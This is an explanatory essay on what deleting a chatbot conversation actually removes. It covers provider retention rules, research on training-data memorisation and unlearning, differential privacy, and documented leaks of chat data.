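People who remember a file may still be unable to delete it. Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017), in *I feel stupid I can't delete*, interviewed 26 users of cloud services about deletions that had gone wrong. They traced the failures to confusing interfaces, a lack of information and an incomplete understanding of how the cloud works, such as where copies are kept. Some people deleted a file from one device and hoped that was enough. Others asked for help or changed provider, which did not always work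 either.

Chats are probably harder to sort through than files because the service often generates their titles, whereas people usually name their own files. A chat titled for a spreadsheet question may also discuss a divorce. A user who wrote prompts at the average rate of the *Promptile* participants would have about 2,300 to check after a year. Almost nobody will do that, so the default setting determines what happens to most chats.

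### Should data carry an expiry date?

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in *Delete* (2009) that remembering took effort for most of history. People had to write things down, store the paper and find it again, so societies forgot most things by default. Digital technology reversed this by making information easy to copy, cheap to store, simple to search and available across the world, so forgetting now takes more effort than remembering.

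He saw two kinds of harm. The first is that whoever holds a lasting record gains power over the person it describes, who can't know who will read it or how future readers will interpret it. The second is that people change, but a perfect record keeps reminding them, and everyone who judges them, of who they used to be. His best-known example is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom a US border guard looked up online in 2006. The guard found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and the United States barred him from entry.

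Mayer-Schönberger proposed giving information an expiry date. Users would have to choose a date when they saved a file, and the software would delete the file on that date. They could pick a distant date or change it later. He mainly wanted people to stop and ask how long they would need something, and he hoped this would make forgetting normal again.

The obvious objection to asking people how long to keep each chat is that they can't know. The woman may need the letter for a month or, if the quarrel over money reaches a lawyer, for five years. If every chat had a date box, most people would learn to pick the longest option without reading it, and would stop thinking about how long to keep the chat. This objection seems right for chats, which people start many times a day. It is weaker against a general time limit that users can extend for the few chats they care about. Gemini's 18-month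 default resembles such a limit, but Google chose the date, so chats are deleted without users having to consider how long to keep them.

Another objection is that an expiry date applies only to the copy that carries it. Feldmar's article was public, and anyone could have saved it. Mayer-Schönberger did not claim that his scheme would stop someone determined to keep a copy. Chats suit his idea better than Feldmar's article in this respect, because one company holds the main record and can delete it on schedule. The scheme would still miss screenshots and copies already in a training dataset.

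Historians have a stronger complaint, since the records they need most are often ordinary letters and diaries that nobody thought worth keeping. If everything were set to expire, they would lose material that no one could have identified in advance. But this argument is also hard to apply to private chats. A descendant might treasure the letter to Tom, but one of Kwesi and colleagues' participants named relatives reading old chats after a death as their "greatest fear". Automatic deletion would protect users who die before they can delete their chats, and those who want to leave an archive could still export one.

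Some critics reply that people will adapt by learning to discount old embarrassments once everyone has them. Mayer-Schönberger doubted that human judgment could change so quickly. Song and colleagues' interviews give his view some support, since most interviewees had read other people's chats and many still worried about how their own would look.

A few users want chats to expire automatically. One of Cao and colleagues' 21 interviewees thought that empathetic chatbots should delete conversations after some months or a year, because people tell them so much. Some of Malki and colleagues' respondents suggested scheduled deletion, and an interviewee in the memory study wanted a timer. These were answers to open questions, so they don't show how many users would accept automatic deletion if a service offered it.

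### What people think deletion does

Users often expect deleting chats to do more than it does. Malki and colleagues showed respondents mock-ups of a fictional chatbot and asked when various things would happen after they pressed "delete all chats". Ninety percent expected to lose access to their chats immediately, which is right for most services. Eighty-eight percent expected their history to be permanently removed within days, although OpenAI, for example, allows itself up to 30 days. Just over half thought that patterns the model had learned from their chats would disappear at some point, and 32% expected this to happen immediately.

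Respondents made a similar mistake about opting out of training. Fifty-four percent correctly said that it affects only future training, but 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

Some people have little reason to delete their chats because they mistakenly think a chatbot must keep them confidential, as a therapist must. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health. Some believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA, which binds US doctors and therapists, also covered their chats.

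Other users expect too little from deletion. Reddit users in Ali and colleagues' sample suspected that ChatGPT merely hid deleted conversations, and one doubted OpenAI's word because it was no longer a nonprofit. Nearly 17% of participants in the 2026 emotional-support survey thought that no control could really protect them. Unexpected data retention adds to this suspicion. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of user-reported problems with chatbots, Gemini users were surprised that their data persisted after steps they had expected to erase it.

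Neither group can test its belief, because users see a chat disappear from the list but have no access to the databases behind it. For this reason, one of Cao and colleagues' interviewees wanted an outside agency or watchdog to confirm that temporary chats had really been deleted.

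## What does deleting a chat remove, and what remains?

Providers publish enough of their rules for a reader to work out what should happen to a particular deleted chat. Suppose the woman wrote her letter to Tom on March 1 and left training on, which is the default in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. On June 1, with the quarrel settled, she deletes the chat.

The table applies the three providers' rules as of late 2026. OpenAI's rules come from pages dated May 2026 or later, Google's from its October 2026 privacy notice and an undated retention policy, and Anthropic's from help pages, most of them undated. A dash means the provider does not make the rule clear. A court order can override any of these deadlines.

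| What exists on June 1 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat in her history | Gone at once | Gone at once | Gone at once |
| The copy in main storage | Gone by about July 1 | Gone by about August 1 | Gone by about July 1 |
| Backups | – | Up to six months | – |
| Memories made from the chat | Saved memories stay | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers | Memory entries stay |
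| Files saved outside the chat | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| A copy that reviewers have read | – | Up to three years | – |
| A de-identified training copy | Stays, no end date given | – | Up to five years, but not for training future models |
| A chat flagged for breaking the rules | May stay, no end date given | May stay, no end date given | Text up to two years, safety scores up to seven |
| A chat sent with feedback | May enter training | Up to three years | Five years |

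### The first months

The chat leaves her screen immediately in all three services. OpenAI adds that its support staff cannot bring a deleted chat back.

The copy on the provider's servers takes longer to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow up to 30 days. Google takes around two months, which often includes up to a month for recovering data deleted by accident. Its encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months, so a version of the letter could still exist in December. Google also warns that outages, maintenance and bugs can cause delays.

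The recovery period helps people who delete a chat by mistake, but it also means an outsider who breaks into the provider's systems in July could still find the letter.

### Memories and files

In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, because the service stores it separately. If ChatGPT has saved the memory "User's mother has Parkinson's disease", the user would have to delete both that memory and the chat where she first mentioned the illness to remove the information, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from the second half of 2026. She would also have to remove it from other chats, saved files, connected apps and the memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers.

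If a user deletes a saved memory but not the chat it came from, ChatGPT may still use the information, because it can also draw on past chats directly. Turning that feature off leaves the chats in place, but OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them to be deleted within 30 days. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

Some of the controls sound more thorough than they are. If the woman selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT will refer to the illness less often, but OpenAI deletes nothing. Li and colleagues describe control through natural language as flexible but often ambiguous, and this option is an example. The memory summary may also leave things out, so ChatGPT may still have the information even if the summary doesn't mention Parkinson's disease.

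In 2026, Anthropic changed what happens to Claude's memory when a user deletes a chat. The older version of memory, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and deleted chats drop out of it. Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, as Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Deleting a chat does not remove the entries that came from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The same applies when a chat expires, so a company that automatically deletes its employees' chats would not delete the memories saved from them.

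This is a step backwards for anyone who relies on deletion. Anthropic partly makes up for it by not saving sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user agrees. So Claude's memory would probably not include the diagnosis, but it might include Tom, since Anthropic lists the people in a user's life among the things Claude remembers. The woman can read and delete each topic in her settings.

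Gemini has the simplest rule of the three. Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. But anything the woman explicitly asked Gemini to save stays until she deletes that too.

Files may deserve more attention than memories. The clinic's PDF presumably names her mother and states the diagnosis, so it could reveal more than the letter. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the Library (or to Space, its equivalent on some accounts) remains after she deletes the chat where she used it. Files in a ChatGPT project stay until she deletes the file or the project. Claude also keeps projects when a user deletes a chat, according to Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*. With Gemini, material may also have reached other services. If she had asked it to add the clinic appointment to her calendar, deleting the chat would not remove the entry.

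### Copies separated from the account

If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. Deleting the chat doesn't remove that copy because Google has already disconnected it from the user's account. If a reviewer read the woman's letter in April, Google could still have it almost three years after she deleted the chat. Google's reviewers read only a subset of chats, though, so the chance that someone read her letter is probably small.

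In its US privacy policy, OpenAI promises to remove deleted data within 30 days, but it makes a broader exception for data it has already de-identified and separated from the account because the user allowed training. In the woman's case, OpenAI had three months to do this. It gives no end date for keeping such copies, so deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not guarantee that later models won't learn from it.

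Anthropic goes further and promises not to train future models on deleted chats. But it may retain de-identified chats for up to five years. To keep its promise, it must either remove the de-identified copy of a deleted chat or be able to tell that the copy came from one. It does not explain which it does.

If a provider cuts every link between a training copy of a chat and the user's account, its staff will find it harder to identify the writer, but the provider can no longer find the copy when the writer wants it deleted. Keeping some link lets the provider delete the copy but makes it less anonymous. For a letter full of family details, being able to delete the copy seems more useful than cutting the link, because the text itself could identify the family.

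Chats that a provider suspects of breaking its rules have separate retention schedules. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI may keep banned content, or content from banned accounts, and states no time limit. Google also makes an exception to deletion for security, fraud and abuse. Automated systems can flag chats by mistake, so a novelist researching a murder might have chats kept without knowing it.

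OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request so it can verify that it complied.

### What users can check for themselves

The woman can confirm that the chat is gone from her history. She can also look through her saved memories, projects and files, and in July she can request an export of her ChatGPT data to see whether it includes the letter.

She can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic met the 30-day deadline, or whether a Google backup still holds the letter. She also can't see whether a reviewer read it, a safety system flagged it or a training dataset includes it. An export wouldn't help much, because it covers data tied to her account, and the provider has separated most of the longest-lived copies from that account.

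Providers also don't say how many chats fall under each exception, so it is hard to judge how much the exceptions matter. Of these copies, the training copy is probably the most likely to exist for an ordinary chat, because it requires only that the user left the default setting on.

### What a model keeps from its training data

Deleting every stored copy of the letter would not change a model that had already trained on it. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, if a training run that began in April included the letter, her deletion in June would not remove it from that run or from the finished model.

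Whether this matters depends on how much of any one text a model keeps. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the real text more likely. A text that appears once, such as a letter, causes only a tiny adjustment, and trillions of other tokens then push the same numbers in other directions. A text that appears hundreds of times pushes them the same way each time, until the model may be able to reproduce it word for word.

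Researchers have known for years that language models can memorise and reproduce text from their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted hundreds of exact passages from a language model, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a text appears in the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered exact training text from ChatGPT, so the problem extended beyond research models.

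More recent experiments recovered far more text from commercial systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

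These results show that a commercial model can contain a nearly complete copy of a text despite safeguards against reproducing it. But the same experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, since people have quoted and copied it across the internet for decades, and nobody has done that with the letter to Tom.

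### Memorised text is often out of reach

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after training, which the model should not have seen. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

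When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages correctly and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out not to be new to the model. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but a short one is weak evidence. If a chatbot finished a stranger's sentence about an ageing mother with "Parkinson's disease", that would not show whether it had trained on the woman's letter.

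Cooper and colleagues also distinguished what a model has memorised from what someone could extract from it. If a model has probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p attempts. Some memorised book passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹, far higher than for comparable new text. Recovering one would still take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

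By this test, Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% could be recovered word for word within 100,000 attempts. The model showed effectively no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data. These results are reassuring in practice, though a better method might recover more.

### Could someone recover a chat seen once?

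In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on rarely seen text. They trained a series of language models from scratch, inserting chosen texts into the training data a known number of times, from zero to 256. These texts included invented biographies with names, birthdays and email addresses. The researchers then checked whether standard tests could identify which biographies a model had trained on.

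Each test's score is how often it would rank a biography the model had seen above one it hadn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. For the largest model trained on the most data, the best score was 0.57 for biographies inserted once, 0.69 for those inserted four times, 0.90 for 16 times and 1.0 for 64 times.

So even someone who already had the text of a biography could barely tell whether it had appeared once in the model's training data. Recovering an unknown text is harder still, though people who know more of it can recover more. When a biography had been inserted 16 times, Wei and colleagues could fill in a missing detail almost every time if they had most of the text, but they did much worse with only the person's name. A stranger would probably need to know much of the letter already to get it out of a model.

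Wei and colleagues also inserted dialogues between people with made-up usernames. Given a username, the model did little better than chance at picking that person's description from ten options. When asked instead for the username that matched a description, it was right up to 34% of the time for dialogues inserted 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. Because these were short written conversations, the results are only a rough guide to real chats with an assistant.

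Commercial models differ from these in two ways that have opposite effects on memorisation. They are much bigger than *Hubble*'s largest model, which had eight billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found that bigger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. But companies also train on far more data, which makes a model less likely to memorise any one text. The same password, appearing once in the training data, was easier to recover from a model trained on a small collection than from one trained on a large collection.

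How much a model memorises also depends on when in training a text appears. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them throughout. This is a reason for some caution about chats, because a provider could use them in fine-tuning, a later stage that trains an existing model on a smaller, selected collection. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorise personal details during fine-tuning, even when the details appear only in the input and not in the answers the model is trained to give. Providers rarely explain at which stage they use chats.

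A model is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a letter it trained on only once. The risk is greater for information that a person repeats. Wei and colleagues trained another model on differently worded versions of the same biographies and could still recover the personal details. A woman who mentions her mother's illness, her own name and her street in fifty chats has repeated those facts even if she never typed the same sentence twice. Reused text, such as an email signature or an access key pasted with each question about the same program, carries the same risk.

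Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, as Cooper and colleagues stress. The risk for a single chat is low but not zero, and no provider can show a user that it is zero.

### Can a provider make a model forget?

Unlearning aims to produce the model the provider would have if it had never trained on certain data. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch is certain to achieve this, but *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as computationally infeasible for large language models. A provider that receives deletion requests every day could never finish retraining.

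Sharded training gives the same certainty as full retraining with less computation. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data. With 20 shards, one deletion would take about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

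Training a separate model on each shard of the data works well when deletions are few and models are small. A chatbot provider would get so many deletion requests that it would have to retrain every shard's model almost constantly. Each model would also learn from only a fraction of the data, a serious drawback when a model's ability depends largely on how much data it was trained on.

Researchers have therefore worked mostly on approximate methods, which change the existing model or the way it responds. Some alter the user's prompt or filter the model's output so that the unwanted information doesn't appear. These leave the original model unchanged, so *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* concludes that they don't remove anything. Others train the model further to do badly on the text it should forget. That may remove the memorised information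 but can damage the model's knowledge of related subjects.

Recent evidence suggests that even training a model further to make it forget information often hides the information instead of removing it. Language models process text in a series of layers, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer before and after unlearning. For most of the five languages tested, the first two-thirds of the layers barely changed. The differences appeared mainly in the last layers, which shape the words the model produces. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically how the final stage can stop showing a fact that earlier layers still encode, so a model that doesn't state a fact has not necessarily forgotten it.

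The hidden information can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models tended to recover supposedly forgotten content when they were later trained on other, harmless data. A model that had never seen the content should not recover it this way. This is a practical problem for providers, who regularly train their models further.

Wei and colleagues tested whether three unlearning methods could make a model forget only chosen texts. They tried to remove half of the texts they had inserted 256 times and leave the other half intact. All three methods weakened the model's memory of the first half, but they also damaged its memory of the second half and its other knowledge.

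These tests use text that a model has memorised well, which is hard to remove. A chat seen once may leave almost no trace in the model, so unlearning it would cost the provider money and possibly make the model worse for very little gain in privacy. Unlearning makes more sense for repeated personal details, where there is something to remove and somebody could plausibly find it.

Unlearning also complicates chat deletion, because methods that train a model to forget a text usually need the text itself. A provider that wants to remove the letter from a model would have to keep a copy until the unlearning was finished, possibly beyond the 30 days in which it promised to delete the chat.

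### Limiting what a model can learn

Since removing information afterwards is so difficult, a provider could instead limit what the model learns from each record in the first place. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. It compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a particular record, such as the letter. For any result that someone might observe in the finished model, the guarantee is:

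P(result with the letter) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the letter) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much difference the record may make, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without the letter had a 1% chance of producing some revealing sentence, including the letter could then raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. Smaller values protect people better, and with ε at 0.1 the limit would be about 1.1%, plus δ.

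Developers usually protect individual records during training by limiting how much any one record can change the model's parameters, then adding random noise to hide its remaining influence. The noise also hides some of what the developer wanted the model to learn, so stronger protection usually lowers the model's quality.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compared four ways of reducing leaks, including differential privacy. Differential privacy sometimes reduced leakage more than the other methods, but its results depended heavily on the exact training settings, and the model often became less useful. Two methods applied after training balanced privacy and quality more consistently, but they lack differential privacy's mathematical guarantee. *TRAP* (2026) reports a newer method that reduced the worst leaks with little loss of quality, in models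 with up to eight billion parameters, which are much smaller than commercial chatbots.

A differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each chat is one record, the guarantee weakens for someone who mentions the same fact in many chats. For ten chats, the limit becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 1, too large to be useful. A developer can avoid this by treating everything one person has written as a single record, but that requires more noise or many more users. The developer must also know which chats came from the same person, which de-identification makes harder.

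Differential privacy would suit topics that many people write about in similar ways, because the model can learn the common pattern without learning much from any one person. It doesn't affect stored copies, so a provider could train with perfect privacy and still keep the original chats in its databases for years.

### Refuse first, then delete

The woman would have been best protected if she had switched training off before March 1. Then the letter would not have entered a training dataset unless she sent feedback, and deleting it in June would have removed most of what was left. In Gemini, where refusing training also means losing the saved history, a temporary chat might have suited her better.

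Switching training off later protects her less. Anthropic also applies that choice to earlier chats, but OpenAI applies it only to new ones, so if she opted out on May 31, OpenAI could still use the letter from March. To prevent that, she would also have to delete the letter before OpenAI made a de-identified copy.

Deleting a chat before the next training run can keep it out of that run, but a user can't see when a run starts or when a provider copies a chat into a dataset. It is therefore sensible to delete a sensitive chat as soon as it has served its purpose, without waiting for a yearly clear-out. Waiting three months, as in the example, gives the provider plenty of time to use the chat.

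Opting out of training can also take more than one setting. OpenAI has separate controls for sharing voice conversations and for the wider working environment of Codex, its coding tool. It may also train on sessions in its cybersecurity access programme even when the main setting is off. Someone who has left training on for a year should first switch it off, so that new chats aren't used, then delete the sensitive chats, and finally check the saved memories and files that deletion leaves behind.

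## Does shorter storage reduce harm from leaks?

Shorter storage reduces harm when an outsider gets hold of a provider's whole archive of chats. It helps much less when an intruder reads chats as they arrive, and it does nothing about copies that other people already hold. All three situations have occurred since 2024.

### How many chats could leak?

If someone has c chats a month and the provider keeps each one for T months, it ends up holding c × T of that person's chats. A leak of the whole archive exposes all of them.

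The table works this out for 40 chats a month. It assumes a 2% chance each year that everything leaks. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows the real one. The last column shows the chance that a particular chat, such as the letter to Tom, leaks before the provider deletes it.

| Retention period | Chats stored | Expected number exposed per year | Chance that one given chat ever leaks |
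|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2,400 | 48 | 9.6% |
| 18 months | 720 | 14.4 | 3.0% |
| 30 days | 40 | 0.8 | 0.17% |
| 72 hours | 4 | 0.08 | 0.017% |

The expected 48 chats a year is an average of 49 years in which nothing leaks and one in which all 2,400 chats do. If the true chance of a leak is ten times higher or lower, the expected numbers change by the same factor, but 30-day storage still exposes a sixtieth as many chats as five-year storage. Most of the gain comes from shortening storage from five years to 30 days, which removes 2,360 chats from the archive. Shortening it further to 72 hours removes only 36 more.

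### Why the real benefit is smaller

The formula should use the full time a chat stays on the provider's servers, which is longer than the advertised period. Google takes around two months to clear a deleted Gemini chat from its main storage, so under an 18-month limit it would hold about 20 months of chats, or 800. A service that deleted chats after 30 days and took another 30 to clear them would hold 80 chats instead of 40.

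Shorter storage also doesn't make accidental leaks less likely, because a database of any size can be left open by mistake. Many of the leaks below happened that way. A smaller archive might still tempt fewer thieves.

A leak can also last for months. If an intruder copies everything for D months, the number of exposed chats rises to c × (T + D). In a four-month leak, a service that keeps chats for 72 hours exposes 164 chats instead of 4, and a service that keeps them for 30 days exposes 200. The difference between the two is then small, though both expose far fewer chats than the 2,560 under five-year storage.

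The number of leaked chats is also a poor measure of harm, because one chat can cause most of it. A single chat about someone's health may be the only one they would mind having leaked. If the letter to Tom is among the 40 chats left, deleting the other 2,360 does little to protect this family. Short storage makes the letter much less likely to still be there on the day of the leak, as the last column shows. But if the woman mentions her mother's illness every week, her latest 40 chats reveal it as surely as all 2,400 would.

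### Leaks that shorter storage would have limited

The clearest case is Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that gives access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The files held users' complete chat histories, some with requests for help with suicide. A wrong setting in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps, had exposed them. The app's owner, Codeway, fixed the setting within hours of Harry reporting it on January 20, 2026, but the database may have been open for a long time before that, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

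Those numbers average about 12 messages per person, so many users had probably tried the app briefly and left. A 30-day limit would have deleted all their chats unless someone had been copying the database while those users were still active.

Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found this kind of fault in 103 of them. This suggests that 2% a year could be far too low for small apps, although the figure isn't a yearly leak rate and doesn't show how Harry chose the apps.

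Earlier deletion would also have helped customers of WotNot, an Indian start-up whose software other companies use to build chatbots. In late August 2024, researchers found 346,381 of its files in an open Google storage folder, which WotNot closed in November, according to SC World's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot’s misconfigured cloud database*. Tran and colleagues describe the files as chat logs, but other reports list passports, medical records and CVs. Old files were still dangerous because a passport scan stays useful to a fraudster until the passport expires.

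WotNot had changed the folder's access settings for one use and failed to check who could then open it. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) reports that WotNot said it usually advises customers to delete such files once they have moved them to their own systems. Any files that customers had already moved were therefore still in the folder unnecessarily.

A larger exposure came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, a company that sells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in an open Microsoft storage folder. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of them were chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Cybernews found no sign that criminals had copied anything, and the files went offline after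 Cybernews contacted the company.

A shorter retention period at 302.ai would have shrunk that archive, but a shorter one at OpenAI or Anthropic would have made no difference, because the leak came from the intermediary. Some of the people affected had written to the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer that used 302.ai, and had not chosen an AI service themselves.

Nobody appears to have published the age of the WotNot or 302.ai files, so we can't tell what share a 30-day limit would have removed. The same is true of the 50,000 children's chats that Bondu, a maker of AI toys, left open to anyone with a Gmail account. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes that case, which came to light in January 2026.

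### Leaks that it would barely have changed

Fortune (2025) reported in late January that the Chinese company DeepSeek had left a database on the open internet with no password. The security firm Wiz found it within minutes of starting to look. One table held over a million log entries, including chats in plain text and secret keys that give access to other systems. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

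The oldest entries, from January 6, were about three weeks old. A 30-day limit would have removed none of the entries, while a 72-hour limit would have removed most. They were in technical logs, not the chat history that users see, so a user who had deleted a chat could not assume that its text was gone from the logs.

Vyro AI, which makes several chatbot and image apps, kept its logs for only two to seven days. It still exposed its users because its log server was unprotected and kept receiving new prompts. Search engines that look for unprotected devices had listed the server since mid-February 2025, and Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) described the leak that September. An intruder who kept copying the logs could have collected months of prompts, even though the server never held more than a week's worth. The logs also contained login tokens, which let someone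 into an account without a password, so a thief could have opened users' older chats as well.

The companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat leaked in a similar way. Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* reports that their developer left open a system that carried conversations between users and their AI companions in real time. The leak affected more than 400,000 people. Shorter storage would do little to reduce harm from this kind of leak, because outsiders could read messages as they were sent.

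The strongest evidence comes from a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, a Dragos team sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained bait, such as a password or an access key that existed nowhere else, so any attempt to use the bait meant that someone had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team found break-ins at three inference providers, companies that run AI models for other firms. None of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated to mid-July, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026). Intermediary resellers were also reading prompts.

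Some of the stolen prompts carried an instruction not to store them. An intruder inside the provider's systems can read a prompt while the model is answering it, so deleting it afterwards doesn't prevent the theft. Some services also ignored the instruction. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reported that OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many such providers, dropped the three hacked providers and removed 125 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) from its list of those eligible for zero data retention. The test covered requests sent by software, not the ChatGPT or Claude apps, but many smaller chat apps depend on providers like these.

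Attackers can also take over a conversation while it is happening, and limits on storage time don't protect users from this. In 2026, Google fixed a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a service that companies use to build customer chatbots. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), the flaw could have let attackers hijack customers' chats and trick people into giving up sensitive information.

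### Share links and other copies

Most chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a web page for it and sending someone the link. In the summer of 2025, many of these pages turned up in search engines. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 from ChatGPT and more than 370,000 from Grok. ChatGPT users had to tick a box before search engines could list their chats, but OpenAI concluded that too many people were sharing things by accident and removed the option (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025).

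Removing the ChatGPT conversations from Google did not remove copies stored elsewhere. A researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. After nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google's index, Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The two collections probably overlap, so adding the counts would include some conversations twice.

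Another leak occurred in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared Claude conversations. Some contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. The search soon stopped working, but many of the pages were still open to anyone who had the link, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026).

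Shorter storage would have helped a little here. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026), deleting a conversation also removes its shared link. If ChatGPT had deleted chats after 30 days, most of these pages would therefore have closed, but a search engine or archive could have copied them first. If the woman had sent her sister a link to the letter and the sister had continued the chat, the copy in the sister's account would have remained after the woman deleted hers.

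OpenAI doesn't let users set an expiry date for links to shared chats, and existing links keep working after a user opts out of training. Links to chats in Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, expire after 30 days, according to *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*. That seems a sensible default, since people usually share a chat so that someone can read it that week.

Chatbot websites can send parts of a chat to outside companies without the user doing anything, and deleting the chat at the provider doesn't delete those copies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined what the websites of 42 chatbots sent to such companies. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to trackers, the analytics and advertising tools that many websites include, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets the tracking company connect a title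 such as "Parkinson's care costs" to a person.

### Insiders and contractors

Staff and contractors with permission to read a provider's chats can misuse them without breaking in. Shorter retention reduces how much an employee who can search the main storage could find, just as it reduces how much a leak could expose.

Shorter storage does little to protect chats that a provider has already passed to reviewers, because the copies made for review can be kept for years after the originals are deleted. Reviewers can also share chats outside the company, as Meta contract workers did when they showed some to reporters. Limiting who can open chats and recording who does would reduce this risk more than deleting chats sooner.

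There is little public evidence of how often staff misuse chats. That is only mildly reassuring, because a user would rarely find out.

### Stolen accounts and shared devices

Someone who signs in with a stolen password sees what the owner sees, including the chat history and usually the saved memories and files, but cannot reach the provider's backups or training copies. Deleting a chat therefore immediately hides it from anyone who breaks into the account later. Deleting it after a break-in is too late, because copying a history takes minutes.

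It is hard to say how often chatbot accounts are stolen. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) described an alleged sale of 20 million OpenAI logins, which nobody seems to have confirmed. Sophos (2026) found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. A buyer can use such a key to run the models at the owner's expense, but the key alone doesn't open the owner's chat history. Sophos also saw criminals claim to collect prompts during other attacks. A strong password and a second login step make theft less likely, and deletion limits what a thief would find.

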